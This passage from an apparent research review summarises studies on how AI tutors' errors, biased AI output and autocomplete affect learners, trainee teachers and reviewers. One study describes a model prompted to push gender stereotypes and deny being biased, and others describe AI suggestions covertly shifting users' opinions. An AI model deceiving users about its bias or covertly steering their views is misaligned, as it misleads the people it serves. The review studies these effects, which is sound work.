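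Few learners get this much help with checking, yet participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because a learner can doubt an answer without being sure enough to report it. When participants encountered errors, they got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a control group whose chatbot made none. Unnoticed errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief that they could succeed at the subject.

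This drop in accuracy gives a rough check on the assumption that half of trainees in the hypothetical training module adopt a given error. In the chatbot experiment, accuracy fell from about 63% to about 27.5% (the midpoint of each range), so roughly 56% of the people who would otherwise have solved a problem got it wrong. It is therefore plausible that half of adults would adopt an error they had just read, but this result doesn't show whether they would still believe it when they started teaching.

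The drop applies only to problems where the chatbot made a mistake. If a chatbot gave wrong help on 7% of problems, the same drop would lower a learner's overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and good explanations on the other problems might offset that.

According to Stevens Institute of Technology, some participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when a topic was new to them, and accepted its answers without checking. Those who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in accuracy. The study had only 177 participants, so differences between subgroups are uncertain, and the difference between men and women has no obvious cause. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests introducing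 such chatbots only after students have first learned a concept, for example when they revise for a test.

The study was a quasi-experiment, so not every comparison was between randomly assigned groups. For instance, participants chose when to consult the chatbot. Someone who asked it about every problem had more chances to meet an error than someone who read the textbook, and may have been struggling anyway. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but they could do this only for differences they had measured. A hidden difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of about 35 points, so the errors almost certainly did harm, though the size of the harm is less certain. Comparisons between people who noticed errors and people who did not are also less certain, because learners cannot be randomly assigned to notice errors.

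### Wrong feedback in a mathematics tutor

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, used a randomized design and registered their plan in advance. They assigned 252 learners to four groups, who all worked on 12 mathematics problems on an adaptive learning platform. Three groups received LLM-generated feedback, which contained errors in none, half or all of the instances. The fourth group received no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the learning gain was the difference:

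gain = average post-test score − average pre-test score

The 0% and 100% groups both gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The 100% group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the 100% group noticed the mistakes, spent longer on the feedback and so thought about it more deeply. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. Confusion could also have caused the extra time, and something else could have caused the learning. Every piece of feedback in this group contained an error, but a worked solution with one wrong step may still contain several correct ones.

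The result also does not show that wrong feedback teaches as well as correct feedback, because the reported advantage is over no feedback.

The result for the group with 50% errors is harder to explain. If errors were harmless, this group should have beaten the no-feedback group too, but the study reports no significant advantage. Perhaps learners soon stop trusting a source that is always wrong but have to judge every message from one that is right half the time. The result could also be due to chance, because with about 63 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. None of the groups resembles learners using a tool that errs in 5% of its messages, who have good reason to trust it and little practice in spotting its errors.

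The abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the 100% group rated it as more useful than the 0% and 50% groups did, but according to another, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. In *Can AI feedback help us learn better?*, co-author Meyer (2025) writes that motivation probably declines as feedback contains more mistakes. That fits the second sentence better, but motivation is not the same as usefulness, so the usefulness result is best set aside.

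Learners' ratings can be a poor guide to quality. *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that programming students rated hallucinated feedback as positively as correct feedback, although experts easily spotted the problems.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the conflict comes from what each team compared. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while the striking result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing faulty feedback with no feedback. Faulty help could easily be worse than correct help but better than no help. Timing may matter too. Learners get feedback after trying a problem, so they can compare it with their own answer, but they can ask a chatbot before thinking about the problem at all.

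Four other explanations are plausible. The researchers tested two of them within their own experiments, but nobody has tested whether any of the four accounts for the difference between the experiments.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Tested within an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics errors were more obvious | Learners rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, so they noticed some of them | No |
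| The number of errors differed | Gains over no feedback at 0% and 100%, but no reported advantage at 50% | Yes, by random assignment (Steinbach and colleagues) |
| Learners had different prior knowledge | Less knowledge went with a larger drop in statistics, but did not change the effect on gains in mathematics | Yes, in both |
| Learners had another route to the answer | Everyone in the statistics experiment had a textbook and web search | No |

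Earlier research on automatic grading offers a clue about which errors learners notice.

 

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied a program that graded students' short explanations of Python code in a university computing course. Students answered one series of problems, saw their grades, and then answered a slightly altered version of it.

When the program marked a wrong answer as right, students learned less, largely because they did not notice the mistake. The program showed a model answer and a labelled diagram every time, which gave students enough information to notice it, but many skimmed or skipped this feedback. Some also seemed reluctant to accept that an answer was wrong after the program had marked it right. Stronger students noticed fewer of these mistakes than weaker students did, and their learning suffered more, possibly because they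 were more confident in their wrong answers.

When the program marked a right answer as wrong, the harm was less consistent. It appeared among students who took part by survey, but not among those who explained their thinking to an interviewer. The researchers suspect that explaining their thinking protected the interviewees.

An error that agrees with what a learner already believes may therefore do more harm than one that contradicts that belief. If the faulty mathematics feedback often contradicted learners' own answers, it would have given them a reason to check again.

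Having another way to reach the answer is not enough for learners to catch errors, since the statistics learners had two and still missed most of them. Checking is easier in mathematics, where a learner can often put her answer back into the equation and see whether it works. A trainee teacher who reads that praise should always be public cannot test the claim this way.

### Detection by students who are told to look

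Students are much better at finding errors when checking is their main task. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students had to find three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1 model. Eleven found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. On average, the students found 56% of the errors. One student solved the problem without looking at the model's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to continue.

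In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice physics problems and asked whether each was correct. Students rejected the two wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92%), but they also rejected the two correct ones in 16 of 76 (21%). If a tool were wrong 5% of the time and students rejected its solutions at these rates, they would reject more than four correct solutions for every wrong one.

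Students who used AI more often scored lower in this survey, and Deutsch and Oca describe this result as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations. However, the score covered all four judgements, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a correct solution. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that heavy users miss more errors.

The detection rates of 15%, 56% and 92% come from very different tasks. A student who guessed would reject half of the wrong solutions in the survey, but would not find three specific errors in a calculation that way. The engineering students had taken or were taking a relevant course, while the statistics learners were trying to learn the subject during the task. Because the groups differed in both knowledge and attention, these studies cannot show which matters more.

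### Shorter answers and stated uncertainty

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried to help learners detect errors by changing how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving a logical fallacy, perhaps because there was less text around the faulty step. Shorter replies did not lead learners to consult other resources more often, so they may do little to help learners catch a false statement that involves no reasoning, such as a wrong definition.

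Another version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant hedging doesn't show which replies are wrong, so learners can only discount all of them, including the good ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need help to stay engaged. Hedging only the uncertain answers would be more informative, provided that those were the answers more likely to be wrong. This study was also a quasi-experiment.

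General warnings have a similar weakness. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested one with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who practised algebra with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils were told that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others were told only to read his messages carefully.

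The pupils who were warned about the fox's advice asked for more hints, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for the others. Their error rate and the time they spent did not differ significantly. Maddox's hints were all correct, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch mistakes. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, and the study reports no learning results.

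### Children, long-term memory and printed material

There is far less evidence on children. Li's dissertation, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (2025), brings together her work on chatbots and autograders, and describes that work as concerning adult learners. Studies of children have mostly addressed other questions.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) examines how children design chatbots and decide what makes them trustworthy, rather than how errors affect learning. In the study, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. If a child's instructions were vague, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Some of the younger students built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, since they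 did what they were built to do. A child who says she trusts a chatbot may therefore not mean that she believes its answers.

Children can spot some errors easily. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children aged 6 to 11 solved visual puzzles and then looked at an AI system's attempts. Even those who could not yet read fluently quickly saw when a solution was wrong. However, pictures are much easier to check than text, and children find it harder to spot inconsistencies in long replies.

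It is also unclear how long the harm lasts. The statistics results come from practice problems during the learning session, and Steinbach and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people did not learn from inaccurate feedback and did not start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate. This suggests that the harm can continue for at least a while after the errors stop.

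Delayed tests are feasible on a large scale. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial of AI support in mathematics that tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week later. The trial did not study wrong information. A similar trial with planted errors would raise an ethical problem, because researchers would have to leave children with false beliefs until the test.

Most of these experiments used chat or feedback, while much training material is fixed text. The closest evidence for fixed text comes from research on reading, summarised in *Reading, Inaccurate Information, and Learning in the Age of AI*, an article on the website of the education company Everspring. People who read a text that called the Atlantic the largest ocean were more likely to give that answer later than people whose text named the Pacific or did not name an ocean. The effect was strongest when readers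 were unlikely to know the right answer, but it also appeared with familiar facts.

A trainee with a printed module is in much the same position as these readers. She cannot ask follow-up questions, and she gets no feedback on her answers that might expose a contradiction. However, everyone on the course reads the same text, so a provider that finds an error can send them all the same correction.

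## Experiments on bias passing from AI to its users

People may pick up biases as well as factual errors from AI. To test this, researchers have given some people a biased system and compared their work with that of people who were not given it.

### What an experiment has to show

To establish bias transfer, an experiment has to show that:

- the AI's output is biased, by measurement rather than assumption
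- users' own work shifts in the same direction
- the work of a control group without the biased AI does not.

Suppose teachers write reports on boys and girls with identical records, and a score measures how much ambition each report credits to the pupil. The gap is the average score for boys minus the average for girls, and:

transfer = gap among users of the biased AI − gap in the control group

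The subtraction matters because people have stereotypes of their own. If unaided teachers' reports favour boys by 5 points and AI-assisted reports favour them by 8, the AI accounts for only 3 of those 8 points.

A shift that lasts after people stop using the AI is stronger evidence that its bias has passed to them, because a shift during use may consist of copied text. Lasting shifts also matter most in teacher training, since a trainee will not have the module open while she teaches.

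### A biased assistant in a medical task

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented disease to test whether biased AI advice causes a lasting shift in people's judgments. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light ones (half had the opposite rule). Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, where they were always wrong.

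The table shows how often people misclassified those samples.

| Experiment | People starting with AI / without | Errors with AI | Errors without AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 84 | 22% | 7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 100 / 99 | 35% | 6% | 18% |
| 3 | 98 / 99 | 37% | 7% | 33% |

In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still made more than three times as many errors as the control group (18% against 5%) once both groups were working without it. In the third, their error rate did not fall significantly after the AI's help ended. They also tended to follow the AI's pattern on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. This suggests that they had changed their idea of what a positive sample looks like, and were not just slow to start paying attention again.

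Noticing mistakes gave limited protection in the third experiment, where 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. Practising without AI first did not help either. The group that began unaided made errors on 7% of the misleading samples, then on 37% once they had the AI's advice. Teaching trainees to do a task before they use AI for it may therefore not be enough, although these participants had practised on only about 50 samples.

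In another experiment, from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

Vicente and Matute showed that a systematic mistake can pass to users. The mistake in their medical task concerned cell colours, not groups of people, so it was not quite the same as a stereotype. They also write that biased advice can affect behaviour "in the long term", but the unaided phase was part of the same task. Individual error rates varied widely, so a minority of participants probably made most of the errors.

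### Whether warnings help

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three later experiments that used the same task to test warnings. In the first, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, some participants read that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The percentages are again error rates on the misleading samples.

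| Experiment | People warned / not warned | AI on: warned / not warned | AI off: warned / not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 / 59 | 13% / 29% | 7% / 19% |
| 2 | 100 / 98 | 17% / 30% | 14% / 28% |
| 3 | 81 / 84 | 32% / 35% | 15% / 24% |

The results are weaker than they look. In the first experiment, the warned group did significantly better only in the second half of the AI phase, and the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was turned off. Another 52 students read that the AI was 80% correct, which is the same information put positively. Their error rates (20% with the AI and 13% without it) were between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

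The second experiment had the clearest result, as the warned group made significantly fewer errors over the whole task. In the third, the warned and unwarned groups never differed significantly, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute still count this experiment as a success for the warning because, after the AI was switched off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than 78 people who had never used it. But the warning's effect should be judged by comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly.

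In all three experiments, however, people who were warned made fewer errors after the AI was off. The pooled reduction is about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 17. A warning therefore probably reduces the bias that people retain after using an AI, even if many still follow it while it is on. It is less clear whether a warning would work for a training module. The AI in these experiments was wrong about one time in six, and a notice that 1% of a module's statements are wrong would probably make few trainees more careful.

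### Gender stereotypes in career plans

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a stereotype can pass from an LLM into students' writing. To check that their AI was biased, the researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B write 1,600 career plans based on short biographies of recent graduates. Each biography balanced "agentic" experiences, such as leading the debate club, with "communal" ones, such as tutoring first-year students, and only the name and pronouns varied. A neutral prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes. A biased prompt told it that men are naturally ambitious and women naturally warm, and instructed it to recommend stereotyped jobs and deny being biased.

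In the second phase, 123 undergraduates each wrote one career plan in a supervised lab. The researchers randomly assigned each student a biography of a male or female graduate and either no AI, the neutral assistant or the biased one. Each plan's agency score was the share of its sentences that a separate classifier labelled agentic. The researchers also recorded whether more than 60% of US workers in the recommended job were the same gender as the graduate.

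| Who wrote the plans | Agency score, men | Agency score, women | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model alone | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 35% |
| Biased model alone | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 74% |
| 40 students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| 41 students with the neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| 42 students with the biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

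The biased assistant changed how students wrote about women but had no significant effect on how they wrote about men. Switching from the neutral prompt to the biased one widened the model's gap by 0.324 and the students' gap by 0.210, so about two-thirds of the added bias appeared in the essays. No student in either AI group reported anything unusual about the suggestions, and those with the biased assistant did not feel more influenced than those with the neutral one.

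The evidence that a biased assistant is worse than a neutral one is stronger than the evidence that it is worse than no assistant. The gap was 0.242 with the biased assistant and 0.117 with no AI, so the estimated transfer is 0.125. Hossain and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but the uncertainty in the two gaps implies a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.27, which includes zero. Two narrower comparisons with the unaided students do support transfer. With the biased assistant, plans about women were significantly less agentic, and stereotyped jobs were more common.

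The results also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping. Students who used one recommended the fewest stereotyped jobs, but the difference from unaided students was not significant. They also recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60% of both women and men, which keeps the rate of stereotyped recommendations low but does not show that the jobs suited the people they were recommended to.

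The experiment does not show that students' own views changed. Students could let the AI draft the plan and then edit it, so some of the shift may be the model's own sentences, and nobody wrote a second plan unaided. The biased model's gap was also much larger (effect size 1.90) than the income effects that Gupta and colleagues measured in generated explanations (0.21 to 0.81). If the shift in users' writing is roughly proportional to the model's bias, an ordinary tool would cause a much smaller shift, and 123 students would be too few to detect it.

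Transfer may also reduce users' bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people's existing gender bias changed with the direction of a simulated AI's bias. But Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment on story writing in which stereotypes persisted even when the model suggested words that went against them. A provider therefore cannot count on a tool with the opposite bias to cancel out a stereotype.

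### A German study that found no transfer

An earlier study had the opposite result. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, analysed German reviews of business plans by 231 students. A classroom group of 52 had tips from an older kind of software. The other 179 took part online, 40 of them without help and the rest with sentence suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The researchers scored each word by the company it kept:

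bias(word) = log(P(word near male terms) / P(word near female terms))

A score of zero means that a word is equally likely to appear near either. All five groups averaged close to zero, and the four online groups did not differ significantly from one another.

The likely reason, which Wambsganss and colleagues propose, is that the assistants' suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. GPT-2's internal representations of words strongly linked male names with careers and female names with family, but tests of the suggestions found no significant bias. The German study therefore does not meet the first requirement for a test of transfer, which is a measurably biased assistant. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues made sure that their own assistant was biased. The German study does show that bias inside a model need not appear in its output, so a provider should test what a tool writes.

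The study could also have missed some transfer. The business case was about ski instruction, which gave students little opportunity to stereotype anyone. A review that linked men with leadership and women with care would contain words with both positive and negative scores, which could cancel out in the average. With 40 to 50 people in each online group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

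### Biased autocomplete and people's opinions

Other experiments have measured both what people write with a biased AI and what they think afterwards. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes one by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to agree with that side in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

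*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, extended this work. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and the use of standardised tests in education (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views moved towards the side that the autocomplete favoured, and the suggestions had more effect than reading ready-made arguments did (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

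*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that participants were unaware of the shift in their opinions, and that explaining the AI's bias to them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. This seems to conflict with the warning experiments on tissue samples. One possible reason is that people who doubt a label can look at the cells again, but they have no such simple way to settle whether the death penalty is right. Many teaching decisions, such as how firmly to respond to a disruptive pupil, are more like the death penalty question.

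### From these experiments to a classroom

None of these experiments followed a trainee teacher from biased training content into a classroom. Trainees could plausibly encounter such content, since researchers have found biases in AI-generated lessons and feedback. The experiments suggest only by analogy that trainees would adopt these biases and bring them into their teaching, and the effect could be stronger or weaker than the experiments found.

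Several differences between these experiments and teacher training suggest a smaller effect in training. Trainees mostly read a module instead of writing with it, and in the autocomplete study reading had less effect than writing. The bias in ordinary material is also milder than the bias these researchers planted. Months may pass before a trainee has her own class, and by then she will have met pupils and watched other teachers.

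On the other hand, many participants in the tissue task followed the AI even though they had a clear rule and could see the evidence. A trainee judging whether a quiet pupil lacks confidence has no such rule. She may also use AI every week to write lesson plans and reports, which would renew the influence instead of letting it fade.

A study could settle the question by randomly assigning trainees to two versions of a module that differ in one pattern, such as which pupils the scenarios describe as needing firm discipline. Each trainee would write feedback on a set of essays, with pupils' names varied at random, before the module, straight after it and again after two terms of teaching. Observers who did not know which version she had read would also record whom she praised and corrected in lessons. The result would be:

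transfer = change in gap with the biased module − change in gap with the other module

The study would need about 390 trainees per study group still teaching at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That number could roughly double if each seminar group were assigned a single version so that trainees with different versions do not compare notes.

An ethics committee would probably not let researchers add a racial stereotype to the training of people about to teach children. But a provider that found a bias in a course already in use could send the corrected version to a random half of its training centres one term before the rest. Comparing the two groups of trainees on school placement that term would show how much the old version affected their teaching.

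## Tests of human reviewers and automated checks

Errors and biases in generated material do harm only if reviewers and automated checks miss them. Researchers have compared a few ways of checking, but they have rarely studied reviewers reading a training module before its release. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as trainee teachers weighing AI advice or scientists checking answers about their own papers.

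### Judging before reading the AI's advice

Suppose a pupil rarely speaks when the teacher questions the whole class, but takes notes, finishes the work and joins in during other kinds of lessons. An AI recommendation describes the pupil as disengaged and advises calling on pupils at random. It treats silence as proof of low engagement and ignores everything else the pupil does, even though it sounds professional and many teachers do call on pupils at random.

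Yan used this scenario and 11 others to test whether trainee teachers do better if they decide for themselves before seeing such advice. For each scenario, trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched a key that seven experts had reviewed, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

Yan randomly assigned 240 trainees at a Chinese university to three equal groups. The first group answered, read the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The second read the recommendation along with the scenario, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise. The third worked without AI. In both AI groups, six of the 12 recommendations matched the experts' key and six contained a teaching error. The results below exclude trainees who failed an attention check or rushed.

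| Final answers | Judged first (72 trainees) | Saw advice first (76 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: wrong in another way | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Good advice: right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it before making their own judgment did significantly worse than those who had no AI. Trainees who judged first did about as well as the group without AI. They chose better plans and better reasons. The reasons matter because a trainee who picks a sensible plan for a bad reason may misapply it with the next pupil.

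Judging first only partly protected trainees. In about 10% of the misleading cases, trainees in that group changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In both groups, trainees rated their confidence at about 77 out of 100 when right and about 64 when wrong. A provider that asks reviewers to flag only what they feel unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

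Yan suggests that a first answer gives trainees something to compare the advice with. It could also make them stubborn, so that they gain less from good advice. The two groups did not differ significantly when the advice was good, but the experiment was too small to rule out this effect.

That possible cost matters because half the advice in the experiment was misleading, far more than a trainee would normally meet. If b is the share of advice that is misleading, and c is the number of percentage points lost by judging first when the advice is good, then:

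net gain in accuracy = b × 16.2 − (1 − b) × c

In the raw results c is 1.0, so judging first improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. After adjustment for trainees' earlier scores, c is nearer 4.5, which raises that threshold to about 22%. The adjusted estimate of c is very uncertain, ranging from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. Most expert audits of generated teaching material found errors in fewer than 20% of outputs, so with a good tool, judging first might make little difference to overall accuracy. But trainees used to good advice would probably check it less, so judging first might protect them more.

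The experiment has other limits. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and every trainee saw the scenarios in the same order. Trainees read fixed recommendations, drafted by GPT-4 and edited by Yan, and could not ask follow-up questions as they could with a chatbot. The same seven experts reviewed the answer key and the advice. Two weeks later, on new scenarios without AI, the judge-first group scored 47.2% and the advice-first group 40.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging first may therefore help with the immediate task without improving trainees' judgement in general.

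### Recognising AI-generated feedback

Trainees often cannot tell when an AI has written something, though they might check it more carefully if they knew. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues gave each of 273 trainee teachers in Germany one written comment on a flawed learning goal about right-angled triangles. Ten education professionals, ten students and ChatGPT-4 had written ten comments each. When asked which of the three sources had written their comment, trainees correctly identified the AI's comments 36% of the time, experts' 40% and students' 46%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

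Trainees seem to have used length to judge who wrote a comment, since the comments they attributed to experts were longer than those they attributed to AI. Among trainees who received an AI comment, those who thought a fellow student had written it rated it 1.2 points more useful on a ten-point scale than those who correctly identified it. But it is unclear whether these beliefs affected the ratings, since some trainees may have attributed a comment to AI because they disliked it.

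The trainees then rewrote the learning goal. They carried out 52% of the AI's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the students'. The quality of a comment predicted how much of it they used, but their beliefs about its source did not. This is encouraging, but they were instructed to carry out the suggestions rather than their own ideas, so the experiment cannot show whether trainees would reject bad advice.

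The same data give a rough detection rate for the people who wrote the comments. The learning goal was a single sentence with three flaws, and all the writers had a list of criteria for a good goal. The experts' comments pointed out 2.2 of the three flaws (74%), the AI's 2.3 (78%) and the students' 1.3 (43%), averaged over the trainees who received them. The experts may have noticed flaws that they chose not to mention. Still, they left out about a quarter of the flaws in one sentence, so a provider should not assume that an expert will report everything wrong with a 40-page module.

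### Teachers and generated graphics

Experienced teachers can also accept generated material without asking for its sources. *Beyond Text* (Tseng, Lam et al., 2025) describes workshops in New York where 12 educators used Claude 3.5 to make games, charts and animations for pupils. In all but one case, the model gave no sources for its data. Some educators asked for references, but others were "surprisingly uncritical". One science teacher praised the "reliable data" and only realised it had no sources when a researcher asked how she knew it was reliable.

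Her trust did no harm here, because the researchers later checked the facts in the educators' projects and found them accurate. But several diagrams were wrong. One showed gravity and the normal force (the push of a surface on an object resting on it) in the wrong directions. Another left out the open circle that marks a "greater than" value on a number line. A primary teacher did notice that her animated dominoes fell without touching each other, and thought pupils could learn from finding the fault.

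All 12 educators described themselves as new to LLMs, and they had 45 minutes to build something, so they were designing rather than reviewing. However, teachers often encounter generated material under similar conditions. A provider should probably have each graphic checked by someone who did not make it, with the labels and arrows checked separately from the text.

### Specialists and invented citations

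In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested ten scientists and engineers as reviewers, each with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each reviewer chose three papers they had written and asked a question-answering system about them. The reviewers first read the answers and pointed out any faults they saw, then went through them again with a list of questions about particular kinds of error.

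| Error | Specialists who reported it unaided | Specialists who reported it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The specialists were very good at finding errors of substance. One asked what a diffractive optic is and saw at once that the answer named reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle the device works on. The list added little for errors of this kind, because the specialists had already reported them. But only one specialist noticed invented citation details unaided, and only because the system had got that specialist's name wrong.

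The improvement from one to eight calls for some caution. The paper's table shows eight specialists, but its text names only five. Everyone used the list on a second reading, and no comparison group read the answers twice without it, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Nobody counted all the errors present, so the results don't show what share of them reviewers found. The system used Mixtral, an older and fairly small model, but that affects the number of errors more than how people look for them.

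When specialists read without the list, they also found kinds of fabrication that it did not cover, including made-up equations and false claims about how a technology behaves. Reviewers should therefore read without a list first and use one afterwards, since starting with one may lead them to look only for what is on it.

### What "expert" has to mean

These specialists knew the papers better than anyone but still missed invented references to them. They were checking whether the text made scientific sense, which a wrong journal or year in a reference does not affect. Reviewers therefore need more than subject knowledge, and what else they need depends on the kind of error.

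An administrator with access to a library catalogue can check that a reference exists without any subject knowledge, and may do it better than a professor who finds the task tedious. Deciding whether the cited paper supports the sentence takes a specialist. Reviewing advice about a silent pupil takes experience with pupils, which a subject specialist from industry may lack. Even an expert needs to compare many outputs when looking for bias.

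Trainees are poorly suited to review advice about teaching. In the follow-up to Yan's experiment, trainees who had never had AI help chose the experts' plan and reason only 45% of the time. Judging first helped master's students about as much as undergraduates, so more education did not seem to remove the need for a procedure, although the experiment was too small to compare the two groups precisely.

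Experts also disagree about teaching. Yan's panel showed moderate to strong agreement when rating the draft scenarios and answer keys (0.60 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect), and Yan accepts that some scenarios have more than one reasonable answer. A single reviewer's correction may therefore replace one defensible opinion with another. A provider could ask two reviewers to judge contested advice separately and keep it only if both can defend it from evidence.

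### Oak's evaluation agent

Automated checks are attractive because they can cover every lesson. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that makes free teaching resources for schools in England, built one for Aila, its AI lesson planner. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the check, in which GPT-4o scores each lesson on 24 points, such as cultural bias and whether quiz answers are factual. The researchers ran it on 4,985 lessons.

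They then compared the model with teachers on one of these points, the quality of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Good wrong options resemble the right answer closely enough to tempt a pupil who has not understood. Nineteen teachers, all Oak staff, rated 311 questions from 1 to 5, and the model rated the same questions.

Clark and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

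weighted κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

At first the score was 0.17, where 0 means chance agreement. The model gave the same rating as the teacher for 19% of questions and a lower one for 75%, often because it applied standards that the teachers thought too demanding for the pupils' age. The team studied the teachers' reasons and added them to the prompt with examples. Teachers had objected, for instance, to questions where the right answer was a positive trait and every wrong option a negative one. With the new prompt, the score rose to 0.32 and exact matches to 27%.

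Agreement is still weak. For 16% of questions, the model's rating and the teacher's differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. The improvement may also be partly an artefact, because the team based the new guidance on the teachers' comments about the same 311 questions they tested it on. Only one teacher rated each question, so nobody knows how well two teachers would have agreed.

Clark and colleagues prefer a check that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because the stricter check will flag more real problems. That is reasonable if flags take little effort to deal with. But a teacher who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged questions may start to ignore the flags. The comparison concerned how challenging the questions were, so it did not measure how well the model detects false statements.

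### LLM judges as error checkers

Qian and colleagues tested LLM judges more directly on errors, using the study-support messages described earlier. They formed 80 pairs of messages from the same prompts, in which one message clearly conflicted with the prompt and the other did not. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and chose the better message. Random guessing would pick the message without a clear conflict 50% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo picked it 70% of the time, Gemini-Pro 52% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 48%.

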